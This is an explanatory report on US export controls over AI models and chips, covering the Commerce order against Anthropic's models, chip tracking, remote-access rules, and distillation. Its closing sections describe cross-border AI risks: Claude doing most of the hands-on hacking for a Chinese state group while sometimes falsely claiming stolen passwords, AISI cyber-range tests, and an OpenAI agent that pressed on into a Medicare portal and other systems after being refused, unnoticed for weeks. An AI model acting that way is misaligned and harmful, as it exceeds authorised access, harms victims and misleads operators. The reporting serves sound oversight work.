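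Model weights fit this category fairly well, and Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls them "the actual technology item itself". But Lutnick named the models in his letter, not their weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The definition also requires there to be items that people would need Fable or Mythos to develop, produce or use, but Lutnick did not identify any.

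The regulations exempt software that its owner has widely disseminated. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on this exemption. The defence seems weak for Fable, which the public could use but not download, and much stronger for an open-weight model. This is rather perverse, since a developer that gives its weights to everyone, including foreign spies, is safer from export controls than one that keeps them on its own servers.

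The next question is whether anybody has exported the item. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export can be a shipment or transmission out of the United States, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The law treats a deemed export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so showing a controlled design to an Indian engineer in Texas counts as sending it to India. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules.

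A deemed export requires a "release". The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 734.15 Release* covers an inspection that "reveals" technology or source code to a foreign person, and a spoken or written exchange of either. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is "potential access" to technology that the person never sees.

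Finally, an export needs a licence only if some rule requires one. BIS normally publishes such rules, but it can also impose a requirement on one company at once by sending an is-informed letter. It has often used these letters to stop American firms from selling chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. They are confidential, and BIS does not have to ask for public comment first.

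Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. A provision of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

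### One engineer, two kinds of access

When a Canadian engineer in Toronto asks Fable to find the bug in a payment program, the model runs on Anthropic's servers and she gets back a few paragraphs of text. She does not see the model's weights, source code or design. BIS published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of software is not an export if the provider does not transfer the software's technology or source code. Under those opinions, Anthropic has exported nothing to her. The same is true if she moves to San Francisco on a work visa and asks from there, because she still receives only an answer.

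Suppose that Anthropic sends her the weights. If she is in Toronto, the company has made an export in the ordinary sense, because it has sent an item out of the United States. If she is in San Francisco, it has probably made a deemed export to Canada. Before 12 June the company would not have needed a licence in practice, because the Trump administration was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights, but Lutnick's letter introduced a licence requirement.

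If she instead asks Fable for a working program to break into a bank, and Fable supplies it, the answer itself might be controlled technology. Rozenshtein raises this possibility because the regulations cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and the answer could be information needed to develop them. This theory avoids the problem of "release", since she certainly receives the answer. But it would justify restricting certain answers, not the model itself. As the Harvard Law Review essay objects, Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models and did not mention particular outputs.

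### Was the order lawful?

The two best-known legal assessments are closer than their wording suggests. Rozenshtein, writing for Lawfare, finds the government's legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard Law Review essay calls its backing "novel and uncertain". But Rozenshtein mainly argued that export law covers intangible technology and that is-informed letters are an established tool. He also thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export, and the Harvard essay starts from that doubt. The essay could also draw on the text of the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, the day after Rozenshtein's article appeared.

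Commerce could argue that using a model can reveal the technology inside it. In a process called distillation, a company sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude. Under this argument, if enough answers can reproduce the model's abilities, giving people access to the model is much like handing over the technology.

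The essay compares this with how the regulations treat ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, which a computer turns into almost unintelligible object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the definition of a deemed export expressly excludes object code. If that kind of copying does not turn access into a release, it is hard to see why distillation should, and an engineer who asks one question about a payment program is not distilling anything.

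This comparison seems persuasive for ordinary users, but less so for a laboratory that sends millions of questions through fake accounts. Commerce might have been able to defend an order against such customers, but it chose one that covered every foreigner.

The order's breadth is a separate problem, because the rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries and Canada is not one of them. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives some support for a risk from foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that risk to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Commerce could reply that a control limited to China would not work for a hosted service, because a Chinese agent can easily open an account in Toronto. That is a sensible practical argument, but the rule may not allow it, since almost any item can reach China through a third country.

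In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, the bill that BIS had supported. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take this as a sign that current law does not cover remote use. This is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

The procedure is open to challenge too. The four House members asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters don't need one. That may be right for a normal letter under the military intelligence rule, but it doesn't explain how the department could also use the emerging-technology provision without following the steps it requires.

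Washington might instead have tried sanctions law. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services for Russia under a statute on economic emergencies that covers many kinds of transactions. But that statute bars the government from blocking "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has nothing like an is-informed letter. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that neither set of powers clearly supports what Lutnick did.

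On this evidence, the order's ban on Anthropic giving weights to foreigners was probably lawful, if the department could justify the worldwide scope and had followed the right procedure. The ban on foreigners asking a hosted model questions, which had nearly all the practical effect, was probably unlawful.

### Could a court have stopped it?

Legion LegalTech, an American start-up whose software drafts and manages legal cases, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. It had been building Fable into its products and employed developers who worked from Canada. Legion argues in its complaint that no existing export classification covers access to a hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also argues that Fable and its answers are informational materials.

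Congress made such cases difficult to win. People who challenge a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down arbitrary or badly reasoned decisions, but the 2018 export law exempts Commerce's decisions from that act. Judges can still consider whether the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company on the department's trade blacklist argued that the department had exceeded its powers. The federal appeals court in Washington considered the argument but required the company to show an extreme and obvious error, and ruled against it.

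A judge could have reviewed the June order, but probably not the quality of the evidence about the jailbreak. Legion's best argument was the legal one, that answering a question is not an export. Even a judge who agreed might not have found the department's error obvious enough to rule against it.

Legion also had to show that the government caused its loss, since the letter was addressed to Anthropic. In its complaint, Legion claims that Anthropic "took no independent action" and simply obeyed. Phillips-Robins's reading of the letter would weaken that claim, because if the order never covered chatbots or the API, the government could argue that Anthropic had cut off its own customers by mistake.

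Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Judges normally dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, unless the government seems likely to repeat it. Anthropic was in the best position to sue, but it needed its models back quickly and would need the department's goodwill for the next release. HSF Kramer concludes that negotiation may get companies faster and better results than litigation. If other companies follow that advice, courts will rarely decide whether these orders are legal.

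### What Commerce could do next time

The episode produced no court ruling on the theory. The department can still send a similar letter, and Kessler has said that the tool remains available. The June executive order would not necessarily prevent another letter. According to Axios, the White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission said the order "bars" compulsory licensing of model releases. HSF Kramer describes the order as stating only that it does not itself create any licensing. On that reading, the order leaves the export powers that Lutnick used untouched.

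The theory that remote access is an export could also apply beyond frontier models. Mayer Brown warns that any American company that sells AI-driven cloud products to foreigners could face the same treatment, particularly if its product looks for weaknesses in software. Companies might also need licences for foreign employees who maintain their AI systems. A narrower reading is that BIS cares only about models with unusual hacking abilities.

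BIS could publish a standard setting out which abilities lead to a licence requirement. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the export control list for technologies BIS has not yet classified. The same rule would then apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. This would address the complaint about secret, company-specific orders, but only Congress or the courts can settle whether hosted access is an export.

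A future order could affect Americans much less. In June, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign, so American customers had their own reasons to want the order lifted. During the shutdown, HSF Kramer reports, the company changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If it can sort users by nationality next time, it could obey the same order by cutting off only foreigners, who cannot vote for Congress and have little chance in an American court.

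## What means of control work after an AI system has gone abroad?

How much control an exporter keeps over an AI system abroad depends on what the foreign user still needs from it, which may be the running service, the next shipment of chips or nothing. Anthropic could switch off Fable and Mythos within hours in June because it ran both models as a service. Nvidia cannot do the same to a chip in a Malaysian data centre, nor can Meta to a copy of Llama on a hospital's own computers.

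### Licences and inspections

A licence gives the US government the most power just before a chip leaves the country, when officials can still refuse the sale or attach conditions. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set its terms for selling chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China. An independent laboratory had to test every shipment, and the buyer had to screen its customers. The exporter also had to list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

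Refusing a licence blocks future deliveries but does not stop the use of chips already delivered. In May 2026, BIS confirmed in guidance that a Chinese company cannot avoid the licence requirement by buying through a foreign subsidiary (CM Trade Law, 2026). But the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026).

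American officials can carry out an end-use check to find out what happened to chips after delivery. They visit the buyer, look at the hardware and ask who uses it. They generally need the host government's cooperation, and a visit shows only where the chips were that day. Nvidia also sends staff to check on customers' chips.

Investigators also rely on informants. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A whistleblower would receive at least $10 million from a $100 million fine. Fines that large are conceivable, because in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act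 to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports.

### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Location verification could replace some of these visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, because the answer requires a secret key stored in its hardware. The server then measures how long the reply takes.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. It is probably a good deal closer, since cables rarely run straight and equipment along the route adds delays.

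A circle of that radius around a server in Singapore covers peninsular Malaysia and reaches Jakarta. Hainan, China's southern island province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to reply. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland beyond it. It does not show whether the chip is in Malaysia or Indonesia, but using several servers in different cities can narrow down the area.

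The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometres from China, so a reply to a server in Hanoi would show that the sender is outside China only if it arrived within about 1.3 milliseconds. Ordinary network delays might use up most of that time.

A chip's response time puts an upper limit on its distance from the server, but no lower limit. A chip that takes 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore might be in Hainan, or it might be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. A chip that does not answer may be in a smuggler's warehouse, behind a strict firewall, or broken. In either case, officials would still have to send someone to check.

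Even perfectly accurate location data doesn't identify who is using a chip. A company in Beijing can rent a processor that stays in Malaysia, and the processor will pass every location check.

### What Nvidia can see

Nvidia introduced a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. The customer installs a small open-source program on its servers, and the program sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia developed the tool to estimate a chip's location from these readings and from network delays.

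The tool was voluntary at first. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to take part. Nvidia then reportedly required it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

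Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 processors. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when it will start requiring foreign neoclouds to use the tool, or exactly how it will verify locations during audits. The tool can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on the older H100 and H200.

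Smugglers will not install the program, but it could still help catch them. If a company has bought 1,000 chips and the program locates only 700 in its data centre, the company has to explain the other 300. This works only if someone at Nvidia or BIS compares the two numbers, and Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the tool.

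### Why chips have no off switch

According to Jacobs, Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a processor or change how it behaves, and Nvidia designed it this way to prevent fears of a kill switch. Some researchers have proposed chips that would need a digital licence, signed by the manufacturer, to perform a certain amount of computation. When the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until it received a new one. Unlike location checks, this would work on a smuggled chip that never connected to the internet, because its licence would still run out.

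Nvidia objects mainly on security grounds. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. An attacker who stole the key that signs the licences could perhaps shut down thousands of data centres, or issue unlimited licences to smugglers. A fault in the renewal system could do similar damage.

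Foreign buyers have a simpler reason to object, which is that someone else would control the switch. The hospital with its own chips on site is the customer that Washington can hurt least. If those chips needed a new licence every month, the hospital would be nearly as exposed as one that used a hosted model, despite having paid far more for its independence. A few days before Reber's statement, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to ask about suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market.

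Some buyers also worry about tracking, even without an off switch. Fleet Intelligence collects data on how hard each processor is working and how much memory it uses, so a European cloud company that installs it gives an American company a detailed picture of its business. Jacobs reports that Nvidia says customers manage the program themselves and can inspect its code. This should reassure a competent operator about what data the program sends, but not about what Nvidia or the US government will do with it.

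A licence that expires over several years, or a chip that slows down instead of stopping, would reduce both the danger to hospitals and the US government's power over smugglers. The mechanism has to be in the hardware to be hard to remove, so it would probably do little to control chips already abroad.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad within a year, so that it could reliably tell whether someone had diverted them. The department would not have to require an off switch, but it would have to study further safeguards.

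Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be on-site inspections, statements by the company or timed signals from the chip, so the law could turn out strict or quite weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, which would give an operator time to move chips before the inspectors came. Rehman admits having no legal experience, but the objection seems right, and Commerce could meet it by making the inspections unannounced.

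In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said tracking was feasible. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. But two and a half weeks later it made its own tracking tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

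Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the act and two others to the annual defence bill. The first of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. The second, the Match Act, concerns chip-making equipment. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the White House could ask for changes.

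### Megaspeed and the rented chips

Locating exported chips is not enough to control who uses them. Megaspeed International, a company based in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia, rents computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a non-profit research group, linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases.

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records. In 2025 officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and the Justice Department took over a criminal investigation. By June of that year Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) gives this timeline and quotes Megaspeed's statement that its business is "legitimate and lawful".

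The case became a scandal in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, resigned after reports that he had had a relationship with her and that American intelligence officials suspected her of spying for China. NPR had not independently verified the claims. He returned to the job after eleven days, and the new chip rule came out while he was away.

One suspicion about the chips sold to Megaspeed is that they ended up in China. Jensen Huang responded to it before he resigned, saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its processors at Megaspeed. A separate suspicion is that Chinese companies used them remotely while the chips stayed in Malaysia. Counting the chips would not reveal remote use, which many lawyers had thought was legal.

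The November rule addresses the second problem by treating a change of customer as a kind of export. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 H100 chips to serve local banks and later rents half of them to a firm in Beijing. BIS regards the new use as an in-country transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the exporter must warn the buyer about this requirement at the time of sale.

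BIS also tries to prevent companies from evading the rule's threshold for computing power. It counts data centres that share work as one and includes access that a Chinese company gets through an intermediary. If a data centre's operator cannot or will not identify its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale. This gives the exporter a strong reason to question its customers on BIS's behalf.

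The threshold, roughly 760 H100 chips, is low compared with the number needed to train a frontier model. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that rate, 760 of them would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 calculations, the level at which the old AI Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. A Chinese laboratory that stayed under the limit could still use the chips to train small models or to run trained ones for customers.

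BIS has little direct power over the Malaysian company. It can refuse to license new chips, put the company on a trade blacklist or prosecute anyone within reach of American courts. In the rule, BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. But the chips already installed will keep working, so the rule gives BIS more leverage over a company that wants the next generation of Nvidia hardware than over one that already has all it needs.

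Enforcement also depends on current politics. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

### Who controls a data centre abroad

A data centre's owner, operator, landlord or host government may be able to shut out a customer. In April 2026 the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre ended the company's contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough to power tens of thousands of chips, to another company. The US government had investigated Megaspeed for two years without shutting it out.

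American ownership makes Washington's control more direct, because staff at the operator's headquarters can lock out a customer. American operators must still follow part of the November rule. Microsoft can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it faces the same limit on serving Chinese customers as a Malaysian firm.

Host governments are setting their own rules. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These records could help American investigators if Malaysia shared them. Malaysia would also learn from them how much computing power is on its territory and who runs it.

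Model weights need separate protection. When an American developer puts a closed model on servers in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi, it has to keep the weights away from local staff, intruders and possibly the host government. It can encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys in the United States. Some recent chips can also keep them encrypted until they are inside the processor. The developer can also require two people to approve any access.

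The large size of a model's weights makes them easier to protect. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, while a typical answer to a user takes up a few kilobytes. A developer can therefore limit how much data leaves the servers and investigate anything unusual. A host government that seized the building would get the chips, but perhaps not a usable copy of the model.

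The US government currently leaves much of this control to the companies. The AI Diffusion Rule would have attached access and security conditions to approvals of foreign data centres, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The November rule abolished those approvals. BIS could still set security conditions in individual licences or in deals with governments, but companies no longer have a general standard to meet.

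### Hosted access

A company that runs its model as a service has more control than any other exporter, because every request passes through its servers.

Control starts with checks on customers. A consumer may need to give only an email address, a telephone number and a payment card, while a business may also have to give its registered address, owners and intended use. Providers can ask for more before they allow access to sensitive capabilities. Anthropic, for example, chose which organisations could use Mythos.

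Providers can block a region by refusing accounts, payments or connections from it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies that Chinese owners control, wherever those companies operate. This resembles the BIS rule that bases licence requirements on where a company is headquartered. As with that rule, a provider may struggle to trace the real owner through several layers of companies.

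Nationality is much harder to check than location. A network address shows roughly where a connection comes from, and a payment card shows which country's bank issued it, but neither shows citizenship. A provider relying on them couldn't distinguish an Indian engineer in Texas from an American one, or an American in Toronto from a Canadian. A passport would settle some cases, but export law also considers permanent residency, so a provider might need immigration papers as well. Checking these documents for hundreds of millions of consumers would be expensive, and people would have good reason to withhold them.

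Business customers make the problem worse. The European hospital may have 2,000 employees from forty countries, but the model's provider sees only one account and a stream of requests. To identify users' nationalities, the provider would have to ask the hospital to sort its staff by nationality, which could break employment or data protection law. If the hospital bought the service from Amazon, its name might be only in Amazon's records, not Anthropic's.

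Providers rely on monitoring to catch people who pass these checks. Automatic filters examine requests and answers, and investigators look for patterns across accounts. A question about a power station's control software may be innocent on its own but suspicious alongside fifty others asked over three weeks. A provider can see that pattern only if it has kept the earlier questions.

Storing requests to an AI system is a problem for a hospital whose requests contain patient files. Hospitals and banks often ask providers to delete their requests immediately, and some agree. The provider can then filter each request as it arrives but cannot go back through old requests to investigate a suspicious account. A reasonable compromise might be to offer immediate deletion only to customers whose identity the provider has checked carefully, since they are easier to find if something goes wrong.

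### Copying a model without its weights

After a provider closes an account, the customer keeps the answers it has already received and can still train its own model on them, a method called distillation. The new model tends to pick up the skills that the questions covered and to remain weaker than the original elsewhere, but that may be enough for a company that wants, say, a good programming model. The new model may also lack the original's safeguards.

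Providers can limit how many questions each account can ask and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. They can also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training. These measures can only make distillation slower and more expensive, because every useful answer is also possible training material. A large software company that legitimately sends millions of requests a day may look much like a laboratory copying the model, so strict limits would drive away some of a provider's best customers.

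Theft of the weights would be a more serious loss than distillation. A thief would have the complete model, could run it unmonitored and could train away its refusals, and the developer could not disable the stolen copy. A provider has weeks or months to notice the suspicious traffic from distillation, but may discover a successful theft only when somebody uses the model.

Chip controls still matter whether a model is stolen or distilled, because a large model needs many advanced processors to serve many users, and distillation needs processors for training. But running a stolen model for a small team takes far less hardware than building it did, so a shortage of chips would do little to stop an intelligence service that wanted the model for a few hundred hackers.

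### Open weights

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because every download is a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer. The developer can remove the files from its website, but it has no list of the other copies and cannot delete them. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them publicly, and Meta's takedown requests did not restore its control.

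Licence terms still bind users after a model has gone abroad. A developer could sue a European hospital that broke them, and large companies usually comply because of that risk, but a criminal group would ignore them. If researchers discover that a published model is unexpectedly good at something dangerous, the developer can release a safer version, but people who want to misuse the model will keep the old one.

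The decision to publish a model is the only reliable point of control, and the developer has to make it before anyone knows everything the model can do. After publication, governments can restrict only the hardware the model runs on, which affects a large cloud company far more than someone with a single server.

### Who can cut off what

The table assumes that the hospital has kept its own patient files and that its government has not taken over the supplier.

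| Form of export | Who can cut it off | How fast | Can the user recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the user's own building | Nobody remotely, with current Nvidia chips. Washington can stop replacements, and the host government can seize the hardware. | Over years, as processors fail or become outdated; at once if the government seizes them | Yes, while the hardware lasts or if another supplier can replace it |
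| Chips rented from a non-American company | The operator, its landlord or the host government. Washington can threaten the operator's future supply. | Minutes if the operator locks the account; usually weeks or months if Washington acts through chip supply | Yes, if another company has spare capacity and the user kept copies of its software |
| Data centre run abroad by an American company | The operator, or Washington by ordering the operator to act. The host government can cut the power or enter the building. | Minutes to days | Only by moving elsewhere. Seizing the building might secure the chips but not a closed model. |
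| Hosted access to a closed model | The developer, the cloud company that resells it, or a government with authority over either | Minutes to hours | Partly. The user can switch to another model and retest its instructions, but cannot get the same model back. |
| Downloaded open weights | Nobody can cut off the copy. A server company can stop the machine it runs on. | Never for the copy; minutes for a rented server | Yes, from a backup, on any suitable hardware, but the developer may stop publishing new versions |

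## Which dangers of misuse and loss of control cross borders?

Cutting off foreign users makes people safer only if those users are the source of the danger, as they sometimes are. In September 2025, Anthropic caught Chinese state hackers using Claude to break into organisations in several countries. This was misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm.

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website while researching health spending. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human help.) No foreign customer was involved. OpenAI found out only when it reviewed old records. This was a loss of control, in which a system acts outside what its operators authorised and they fail to notice or stop it.

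### Attacks on computer networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker starts with limited access and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which came out two months before the Mythos 5 model covered by the June order, was the first AI model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

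With only ten attempts, luck could explain part of the rise from three to six. But the newer version also finished a second simulated network, aimed at industrial systems, in three of ten attempts. No model had finished that network before, so the improvement was probably real.

Even a 30 per cent success rate would be useful to a criminal with a long list of targets. However, AISI's test networks were easier to attack than most real ones, because nobody was defending them and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. A small hospital or a town council may well have such a network, but a large bank probably does not.

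AISI also tracks how quickly these skills are improving. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a separate set, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length models could handle had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow from 16 minutes to about an hour and a half within a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from the trend. AISI could not tell how much better, because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them.

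### The GTG-1002 spying campaign

Hackers had used a weaker model in real attacks before any of these tests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them.

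Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, such as which data to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes checking the results and approving the next step. A few skilled people could therefore attack many organisations at once.

Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its claims. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

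All of this comes from Anthropic, which did not name the victims. The company had some interest in looking vigilant, but it also had to admit that its product had helped foreign spies. Its estimate of Claude's share of the work is harder to trust than the basic story, because Anthropic could not see everything the hackers did outside Claude.

### Can a chatbot help a novice make a virus?

Governments worry that AI models could teach amateurs to make biological weapons, because a disease can spread even to countries where nobody uses AI. The evidence for this danger is weaker than the evidence on hacking.

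The largest public experiment took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

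The main test combined growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). That difference is too small to be meaningful, so the trial found no benefit from AI on its main measure.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished about six days sooner and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because cell handling is easier to learn from video than from written instructions.

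Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold effect but weak evidence against a modest one.

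The participants had an easier job than a real attacker in some ways, because the researchers supplied the materials and equipment, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. But the participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and the models they started with were about a year and a half old by December 2026, so the result offers little reassurance about current models.

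AISI found a larger effect on planning. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Both this result and the trial's can be true, since a person can have a good plan and still kill the cells. AISI cautions that a model that outperforms PhD biologists on written questions does not necessarily help as much in a laboratory as one of them would. For now, AI may increase the danger from trained biologists who lack a plan more than the danger from beginners who lack laboratory practice.

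Several AI companies have acted while the question is still open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that these companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

Between 4 and 5 am Australian time on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the non-public part of a website that publishes statistics on the use of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian government agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

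The agent read some of the site's internal program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said the site held only aggregated statistics, not individual claims or medical histories. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) summarises a Guardian story that says the agent also got into three other systems.

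Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, has called the harm to privacy "minor". What alarmed his government was that the agent kept going after the website had refused it access, and that Canberra took so long to find out. The documents that the government later gave parliament show the delay:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare portal | 0 |
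| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing "billions" of old agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in an inbox for security tips from the public | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

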